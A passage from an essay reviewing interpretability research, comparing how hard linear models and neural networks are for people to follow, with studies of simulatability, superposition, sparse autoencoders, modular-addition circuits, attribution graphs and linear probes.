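The comparison changes if we count the work needed to answer a "what if" question. Slack and colleagues reused the count from the first question for both logistic regression and networks. When one pixel changes, the linear classifier needs ten new multiplications, one for each type of garment, however many pixels the image has. The network may need 256 to update its hidden units and another 2,560 to update its scores. The linear classifier can therefore take more pixels without making the question harder, provided a person can find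 the right weights.

### Longer rules and new concepts

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied the length of an explanation more directly. They wrote rules, supposedly from a machine learning system, describing which foods or medicines suited various aliens. They used aliens so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people and analysed data from the 367 who met their criteria, mainly by passing practice questions.

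In one pair of experiments, the rule sets had two, five or ten lines. Each extra line added about one second to the time people took to answer, and length had no significant effect on accuracy. But the participants had already shown that they could do the task, had no time limit and knew that accuracy was the priority. We therefore can't infer much from these results about rule sets of 1,000 lines.

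Another pair of experiments, by Lage and colleagues, is more relevant to hidden units. They defined new concepts as combinations of the inputs, then used those concepts in the rules. Each additional concept slowed people by about six seconds, far more than an extra line did. When a rule spelled out the combination in full instead of using a separately defined name, people were faster by about 8 seconds for the foods and 13 for the medicines. Intermediate variables can therefore slow people down even when all of them are defined. A network's hidden units usually have no such definitions, so they are probably even harder to follow, though these experiments didn't test them.

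Questions about a changed input were hard here too. In the experiments on length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer them than to answer questions about the original output, and they got more of them wrong.

### Data scientists and readable plots

Online workers may not be the right people to ask, since opacity concerns what a competent person can explain. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use either the plotted curves of a generalised additive model or SHAP plots for a collection of decision trees. The models predicted income from census data and were about equally accurate (0.907 and 0.904).

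The test included six common problems. For example, the researchers had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike at that age in the plots. Only four of the 11 participants noticed anything wrong with it. One remarked on the spike and did not know what caused it, but decided that it made sense. On average, the participants identified 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence in their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

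Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Those given the additive model read the plots more accurately and with less mental effort than those given SHAP. This fits the mathematics, since an additive model's curves apply to every case and SHAP values may not. But the two groups also saw different kinds of plot, which could explain some or all of the difference.

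Neither group did well. Fewer than 6% of participants could correctly explain what the score on the single-prediction plots meant, and fewer than 2% could for the other plots. For some participants, the researchers had swapped the names of the inputs so that the least important ones appeared to matter most. These participants were less confident in the model but rated it about as ready for use as the others did. An additive model has no interactions to untangle, so these failures come from the tools and their users and aren't evidence of a difference in kind.

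### A linear text classifier and a large network

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, including Lipton, made the closest comparison between a high-dimensional linear model and a large network. They trained a logistic regression, with an input for each word in its vocabulary, and BERT, a large network that reads the words in order, to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The logistic regression was 87.8% accurate and BERT was 89.8% accurate.

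The 173 participants first guessed how a model had classified a review. They then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the model's confidence, without changing what it said about the stay. In 20 practice rounds they saw the model respond to each edit, and most groups also saw the important words highlighted. The ten test rounds had no highlighting.

Hardly anyone learned to predict either model. Without explanations, people guessed the linear model's output correctly 53% of the time and BERT's 57% of the time. Highlighting words by their weights raised the linear figure to 54.5%, not a significant improvement. So with enough inputs, a linear model can be about as hard to predict as a network, much as Lipton had argued. But this is weak evidence that the two are equally hard to predict, because a real difference might not show when scores are this close to chance.

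The editing task was more revealing:

| Model and explanation during practice | Confidence reduced in practice (points) | Confidence reduced in the test (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, none | 8.0 | 5.9 |
| Linear model, its weights | 21.3 | 8.9 |
| BERT, none | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| BERT, LIME | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 16.5 | 10.4 |
| BERT, weights of a linear imitation | 22.6 | 14.9 |
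| BERT, the same with a list of 40 key words | 29.9 | 23.6 |

The weights helped people a great deal while they were visible, but in the test, when they were hidden, the gain was only about three points and of borderline statistical significance. For BERT, people who had seen explanations from either of the two standard attribution methods were no better at editing in the test than people who had seen none.

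A linear model that Arora and colleagues had trained to imitate BERT did help people. It agreed with BERT on 88.2% of a separate set of reviews. People given its weights and a list of the 20 strongest words for each class reversed 32% of BERT's decisions in the test, compared with 12% for people with no explanation. An explanation based on linear weights therefore also worked for a neural network, presumably because BERT's behaviour on this task was close to linear. The result doesn't show that people understood BERT better than the logistic regression, because nobody who worked on the logistic regression got a list of key words. Each group also had only about 25 people.

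### Replacing the participants with language models

Human studies are slow and expensive, so some researchers now use language models in place of people. In *ConSim* (2025), a language model receives examples of a classifier's outputs, with or without explanations, and then predicts its outputs on new examples. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such simulators can bypass the explanations. If a simulator can predict the output without using the explanation, its score is little evidence of whether the explanation would help anyone. Language models also don't share people's trouble with long lists of numbers, so these tests can't overturn the earlier findings about size.

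*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* reports a more directly comparable audit of human analysts, and its results are consistent with the misplaced confidence that Kaur and colleagues saw.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares a linear model with thousands of inputs to an equally accurate network with the same inputs. Arora and colleagues came close, but BERT had access to word order and the linear model didn't. The other experiments used models too small to extrapolate from with any confidence.

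In a better test, researchers could represent each document by which of 10,000 words it contains, then train a logistic regression and a neural network on the same inputs. They would repeat this with 10, 100 and 1,000 words, matching the two models' accuracy each time. Participants should know some statistics and have software to search, sort and add up a model's parameters, since otherwise nobody could follow the larger models. Without running the model, they would predict its output for new documents, and then its output after one or two words were removed.

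If only size matters, people should do equally well on linear models and networks that need the same number of operations. If interactions and hidden units add difficulty beyond size, people should do worse on the networks, especially on questions about how removing words changes the score. For the linear model, those questions take one lookup per removed word once a person has the original score, so performance should barely fall between 10 inputs and 10,000. Including a neural additive model as a third condition would help separate the effect of hidden units from that of interactions.

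Requiring equal accuracy creates problems. If the data contain few interactions, the network may learn something nearly linear, and this may make the gap small. If they contain many, the network will usually be more accurate, and the researchers would have to reduce its accuracy, perhaps by stopping its training early. That could itself change how easy the network is to follow. In *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2019), people needed 8.00 steps on average to complete a task with a model trained to be easier to explain, and 11.45 with a normally trained one. The experiment would therefore need several datasets and several ways of training the network. It would also need about 500 independent answers in each condition to reliably detect a gap as large as the one Slack and colleagues found on "what if" questions.

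## Studies of the features that networks learn

A hidden unit can help explain a prediction only after someone finds out what it responds to. This task is the strongest candidate for a difference in kind between neural networks and linear models, because linear models have no hidden units.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that many supposed puzzles of deep learning also occur in much simpler models. One is double descent, in which a model's error on new data first falls as it gets more parameters, then rises as it starts to fit noise, and falls again once it has more than enough parameters to fit the training data perfectly. Wilson reproduces this curve with a linear model and traces double descent back to at least 1989. Part of the explanation is that a model with more inputs can fit the same data with smaller weights, which usually make it less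 sensitive to noise. For example, if the only training patient has a value of 1 on every input and should get a score of 1, a model with one input needs a weight of 1. A model with 100 inputs can use weights of 0.01, whose squares add up to 0.01 rather than 1.

These puzzles concern why a model predicts well, not why it gives a particular output. Wilson's paper is more relevant for the difference he thinks remains once they are explained. He writes that representation learning "is largely what sets neural networks apart". Most other models apply weights to functions of the inputs that someone fixed in advance, like the squares and products in polynomial regression, whereas a network also adjusts the functions. Photographs of two people facing the same way can differ in almost every pixel, but a network that predicts the angle of a face can learn internal variables that are nearly the same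 for both. Wilson adds that representation learning isn't unique to networks, since some kernel methods learn their own measure of similarity.

### Unnamed factors in older statistics

Statisticians have worked with unnamed variables for more than a century. Factor analysis, which the psychologist Charles Spearman introduced in 1904, models each measurement as a weighted sum of a few unobserved factors, plus noise. The method estimates the weights, known as loadings, from the correlations between the measurements. It doesn't provide names for the factors or determine them uniquely.

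Suppose four school tests have the loadings in the first two columns of this table. We would probably call the factors verbal and mathematical ability. But we can also rotate the factors by 45 degrees, which replaces them with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2:

| Test | Verbal | Mathematical | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Reading | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
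| Algebra | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Geometry | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | −0.57 |

A student with 1 on the verbal factor and 0 on the mathematical one has 0.71 on both of the new factors. The first version predicts a vocabulary score of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The second predicts 0.57 × 0.71 + 0.57 × 0.71, which is the same apart from rounding. For algebra, both predict 0. The two versions give the same predictions for every student and the same correlations, as would a rotation by any other angle. We therefore can't determine from these data whether students have a verbal and a mathematical ability, or a general ability and a leaning towards words or numbers. Psychologists often choose the rotation in which each test depends mainly on one factor because it is easier to read, although it fits no better than the others.

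Older models also have unnamed internal variables, but these can be eliminated from the formula. Suppose a college predicts grades as 2 × verbal + 1 × mathematical, where the verbal factor is the average of a student's vocabulary and reading scores and the mathematical factor is the average of the algebra and geometry scores. The prediction is then vocabulary + reading + 0.5 × algebra + 0.5 × geometry, which explains any student's prediction exactly without requiring us to decide what the factors mean. A network's hidden units can't be eliminated this way, because each one passes its sum through a nonlinear function.

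The nonlinear function makes a network easier to interpret in one respect, because it fixes the rotation. If two hidden units receive 1 and −1, max(0, z) turns these into 1 and 0. If we first rotate the two numbers by 45 degrees, the units receive 1.41 and 0 and pass both on unchanged, and rotating back gives 1 and −1. Because rotation changes what the layer computes, we have a reason to look for meaning in individual units that we don't have for factors. But in a language model, much of the information is in a long list of numbers that the layers read and add to mainly through weighted sums, and we can rotate that list freely if we adjust the weights to match. Depth also makes interpretation harder, because a feature in the tenth layer is built from features in earlier layers, and a wrong name for one of those can lead to wrong names for everything that depends on it.

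### More features than neurons

Even a hidden unit that we can't rotate away may not have a single meaning. Suppose a network has only two neurons (another word for hidden units), which can take negative values, to record whether a text is about football, Brazil or opera. The network can give each topic its own direction, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for football, (−0.5, 0.87) for Brazil and (−0.5, −0.87) for opera. To read off a topic, a later layer multiplies each neuron's value by the corresponding number in that topic's pair, adds the results and applies max(0, z).

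| Topics of the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Football reading | Brazil reading | Opera reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Brazil | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Opera | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Football and Brazil | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are exactly right for a text with one topic, too weak for a text with two, and useless for a text with all three, so the arrangement works well only if the topics rarely occur together. This overlap is called superposition, and Gorton and Lewis attribute adversarial examples to it. Although each topic has a precise direction, neither neuron has a simple meaning, since the first one's activation rises for football and falls for both Brazil and opera.

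In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained small networks of this kind. When the features were rare enough, the networks stored more features than they had neurons, while a version without the nonlinear function stored at most one feature per neuron. In the example, a text about football gives raw readings of −0.5 for Brazil and opera, and only the nonlinear function, max(0, z), removes these errors.

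A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo superposition. It is a separate network that turns the neurons' values into a much longer list of features, most of which should be zero for any one text, and then rebuilds the original values as a weighted sum of those features. Training minimises

squared error of the rebuilt values + λ × (sum of the features' strengths)

The second term is the lasso penalty again, applied to how strongly the features respond to each text instead of to a model's weights. Describing data with more features than measurements isn't new either. The neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field did this with small patches of photographs in the 1990s.

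The penalty can lead an autoencoder to learn features that the network doesn't use, much as the lasso can create an illusion of sparsity. Suppose many texts are about Brazilian football, so that the neurons often have values of 0.5 and 0.87. The autoencoder can reproduce these values with the football and Brazil features at a strength of 1 each, for a penalty of 2λ, or with a single new feature that points in exactly this direction, for a penalty of λ. An autoencoder with room for a fourth feature can therefore reduce the penalty by adding one for Brazilian football, even if the network itself always treats the two topics separately.

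Autoencoders also miss much of the information in a model's internal values. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4. When they replaced the model's internal values with the autoencoder's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues reported that autoencoders found features in language models with random, untrained weights that were about as interpretable as those from trained models. Some interpretable features may therefore reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the network has learned.

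### A network that adds around a circle

The most complete account of a network's features comes from a very simple task. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a network that adds two whole numbers modulo 113, so the count returns to 0 after 112. The network is a small transformer, the type used in current language models, which uses a mechanism called attention to combine information from different positions in its input. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it learned to add nearly all the others correctly.

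No linear model can do modular addition if its inputs only specify which two numbers to add, for the same reason that none can compute exclusive-or, which is addition modulo 2. Across all pairs of numbers, the scores for the correct answers have the same total as the scores for the answers that are one too high, so the correct answer can't always score highest.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network places the numbers around a circle. For a given frequency k, each step from one number to the next is k/113 of a full turn. The network then uses trigonometric identities to combine the two angles, and scores each possible answer c by

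cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

At each frequency, the score for a candidate answer c is 1 when c is correct. A single frequency would give almost the same score to some wrong answers, so the network adds the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and the answer that is one too high would score about −2.

This formula accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 closely follow a simple formula with a single frequency. When Nanda and colleagues replaced those units with their formulas, the network's error measure rose by only 3% and its accuracy didn't change. Keeping only the five frequencies in the outputs reduced the error measure by 70%, while removing any one of the five raised it significantly.

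From the dimensions that Nanda and colleagues give, the network has about 227,000 parameters, so Søgaard might not count it as small, and it doesn't refute his hypothesis that no small model is opaque. But it raises a problem for his claim that networks are opaque because they are big. Nanda and colleagues decoded the network by finding variables in which its calculation is short, and its size stayed the same. Søgaard could reply that a network with such a short description was never really big, but then "size" means the length of the shortest description, which we can't tell until we know which variables to use.

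The work also took a lot of manual effort, even though the task had a known answer and the network had only one layer. The cosines were easy to recognise because mathematicians have used them to describe repeating patterns for two centuries.

### One network, several explanations

Researchers still disagree about how these networks add. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar transformers to add modulo 59. They concluded that some use the procedure Nanda and colleagues had described, which they call the Clock, while others use one they call the Pizza. A Pizza network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle and checks which line through the centre it lies on, rather than adding the two angles.

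A clock face shows why this works. The pairs 12 and 1, 11 and 2, and 10 and 3 all add up to 1 o'clock, and their midpoints all lie on the same line through the centre. The weakness is that opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, all have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums differ. The network's confidence in its answer should therefore fall as the two numbers get closer to being opposite, and Zhong and colleagues found this in one kind of transformer. When they isolated one of that network's circles, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in its outputs and the Clock formula for about 75%. Someone who had tested only the Clock formula might have considered 75% a partial success.

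Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute this conclusion. They took a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained and grouped each network's neurons by frequency. In the groups they examined, two principal components accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the neurons' inputs, and both networks had the flat disc shape expected of a Pizza. They also compared 703 trained networks of four designs. The two transformer designs gave almost indistinguishable results, and the team concludes that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. A simpler design, which keeps the two numbers' positions separate instead of adding them, learned a doughnut shape, but the team shows mathematically that the disc is a flattened version of the doughnut. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm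 for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), by some of the same researchers, likewise argues that different designs all carry out one abstract algorithm.

Everyone in this dispute agrees about the circles and the frequencies, but they disagree about how the network combines two positions on a circle and whether two procedures that differ in detail are really the same. The disagreement is fairly narrow, but it has lasted for nearly three years, even though this is one of the most carefully studied small networks and researchers can inspect every parameter.

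Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one explanation of a network meets the field's own standards. They trained a network with two inputs and two layers of three hidden units to compute exclusive-or. Its 25 parameters were few enough that they could check every candidate explanation. They found 85 circuits, which are parts of the network that still give the right answers when everything else is removed. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, such as "and" and "or", that were consistent with the neurons' values. In total, there were more than 45,000 explanations.

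Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from a logical procedure and looking for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps. "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" are equivalent, but they have different intermediate steps. The researchers tested only two candidate procedures and found perfect matches for both, in 159 places altogether. As the hidden layers went from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

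The number of explanations is large partly because two explanations count as different if they assign the same logic to different neurons. Exclusive-or also has only four basic cases, so many candidates can match them all. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the problem doesn't seem to be limited to small tasks. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

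Méloux and colleagues borrow the term *identifiability* from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely. A factor model is not identifiable, because rotating its factors leaves the fit unchanged. Breiman described multiplicity among different models that fit the same data, whereas the multiplicity here arises within a single trained network. A fitted linear model has only one list of contributions for a given reference point, even if people can ask other questions about the model.

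The 25-parameter network can be explained in many ways, but it isn't a counterexample to Søgaard's hypothesis, because anyone can work through the four cases by hand and see why it gives each answer. But we have no reason to prefer one higher-level description of it to another, and in a network too large to work through by hand, a higher-level description is the only kind of explanation a person could follow.

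### Tracing features through a language model

In March 2025, Jack Lindsey, Emmanuel Ameisen and their colleagues at Anthropic published a method for tracing features through a language model using what they call an attribution graph. They trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features in total, to stand in for the hidden units of Claude 3.5 Haiku. For a given prompt, the graph shows which features are active and how much each contributes to the next.

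In one example, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features related to Dallas activated features related to Texas, and these, together with features for "capital", led to the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the features do what their labels suggest, because the researchers correctly predicted the effect of changing them.

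The graphs depend on a linear approximation. The researchers hold the model's attention fixed at its values for that prompt, so the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, as in a linear model. We can therefore read each part of the graph as a list of contributions. But the numbers apply only to that prompt, and the graph doesn't show why the model's attention took those values.

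The graphs are also incomplete, and each includes error terms for whatever the features fail to capture. In a smaller model, the features without these terms gave the same most likely next word as the original model only about half the time. The researchers wrote that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the graphs captured only a fraction of what the model was doing. Their published cases come mostly from that quarter, and "satisfying" is their own judgement. By contrast, a linear model's contributions, however many there are, add up exactly to its output.

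### Whether linear tools are enough

A lot of what researchers have found inside networks is linear. Topics correspond to directions, later layers detect them with weighted sums, and adding or removing a direction often has the expected effect. This could mean that the tools statisticians developed for high-dimensional data are enough to understand networks too. It could also mean that the tools work only after somebody has found the right variables, which is the difficult part.

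Linear probes are the best evidence for the first reading. A probe is a simple model, usually a logistic regression, that predicts a concept chosen by the researcher from a network's internal values. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline appeared on the front page or an athlete plays basketball. They compared standard methods that use the raw internal values of the language model Gemma-2-9B with probes that use the features of a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder features did better on only 2.2% of the datasets. On average, they didn't help even when there were few examples, when one answer was rare or when some labels were wrong, where a short list of meaningful features ought to help.

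An earlier study from Anthropic had slightly favoured autoencoder features, and Kantamneni and colleagues show how an unequal comparison can produce such a result. When they let the autoencoder probes use every word of a text and the ordinary probes only the last one, the autoencoder probes won 19.6% of the time. That share fell to 8.7% when they gave the ordinary probes a good way to use the whole text too.

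Some of the features were also narrower than their labels. One that apparently detected mentions of living rooms scored 0.99 on English texts (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) but only 0.64 on French translations of them. Another helped to tell AI-written text from human text, but it responded mainly to punctuation, because the AI texts in that dataset more often ended with a full stop. Because the feature was readable, it led the researchers to this flaw in the data, but they found that an ordinary logistic regression could have revealed it too.

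These results show that old linear methods detect a known concept better than the newer alternative does, but detecting a concept doesn't explain the network. A probe on one layer of Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 unnamed inputs, so its weights are harder to interpret than those of Lipton's diabetes model. A probe also needs labelled examples, so it can't find a concept that nobody thought to look for. And it shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it.

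Imitating a whole network with a linear model has a different limitation, which is that a close imitation can still be much less accurate than the network. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear model to the network's predictions. The linear model accounted for 92% of the variance in those predictions but only 67% of the variance in actual costs, compared with 87% for the network and 78% for an ordinary linear regression. Eshbaugh concludes that the imitation misses what makes the network better than a linear model.

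The conclusion is plausible, but the last figure is strange. If all three were least-squares fits judged on the same data, the gap between 78% and 67% would mean that a simple linear correction could remove most of the network's remaining error, which training should already have done. In a clearer example from the same paper, a network learns the function x × sin(x) almost perfectly, and no linear approximation of the network captures any of it.

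Anthropic's more recent work gives the first reading its most impressive support. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) introduces a method called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in the model's internal values would affect its outputs at that point in the text and later, then average these rates of change over 1,000 texts. The averages let them treat the rest of the network as a single linear model, which turns any internal state into a score for each word in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are the ones that this state generally makes the model more likely to produce.

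In one example, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five. The words "halfway" and "done" scored highly as it counted, although neither was in the prompt or the answer. When the researchers suppressed the directions that correspond to words, the model could still write fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning. The method uses an average slope, which is about as simple as a linear tool can be. Each direction is named after a word in the model's vocabulary, so nobody has to guess what it means or collect labelled examples first.

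The vocabulary is also the method's main limitation. The method finds only concepts that correspond to a single word or piece of a word, and Gurnee and colleagues report that most of the model's features lie outside the space it describes. In roughly the first third of the layers, the results are mostly uninterpretable. Because there are more words than dimensions, the same internal state can also be written as many different combinations of words. In the two-neuron example, football plus Brazil gives exactly the same values as *minus* opera. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few words at a time, none with a negative strength. That would select football and Brazil, but they acknowledge that the number of words to allow is somewhat arbitrary.

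Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime number are a good case for comparing the two readings. Researchers looked in these networks for the frequencies that explain addition, and found that the networks used all of them. Multiplication seemed to need a different and less interpretable procedure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that it seemed so because researchers had used the wrong variables. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, which include every number except 0, so we can replace each of these numbers with its position in the list. To multiply 2 by 6, we add their positions, 2 and 3, and find the number in position 5, which is also 5. This is correct because 12 is 5 more than 7. In terms of these positions, multiplication is addition around a circle, and the network uses only a few frequencies.

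Both analyses are linear, since each rewrites the same internal values as weighted sums, much as we rotated the factors behind the school tests. So a linear tool was enough, as the first reading holds, but a linear tool had also made the network look diffuse, and researchers could not have learned from the tool itself that it was the wrong one. They needed the list of positions, which Carl Friedrich Gauss had described in 1801. For most of what a language model does, nobody has a list like that to try, and if Boge is right, people may not yet have concepts for some of the variables.
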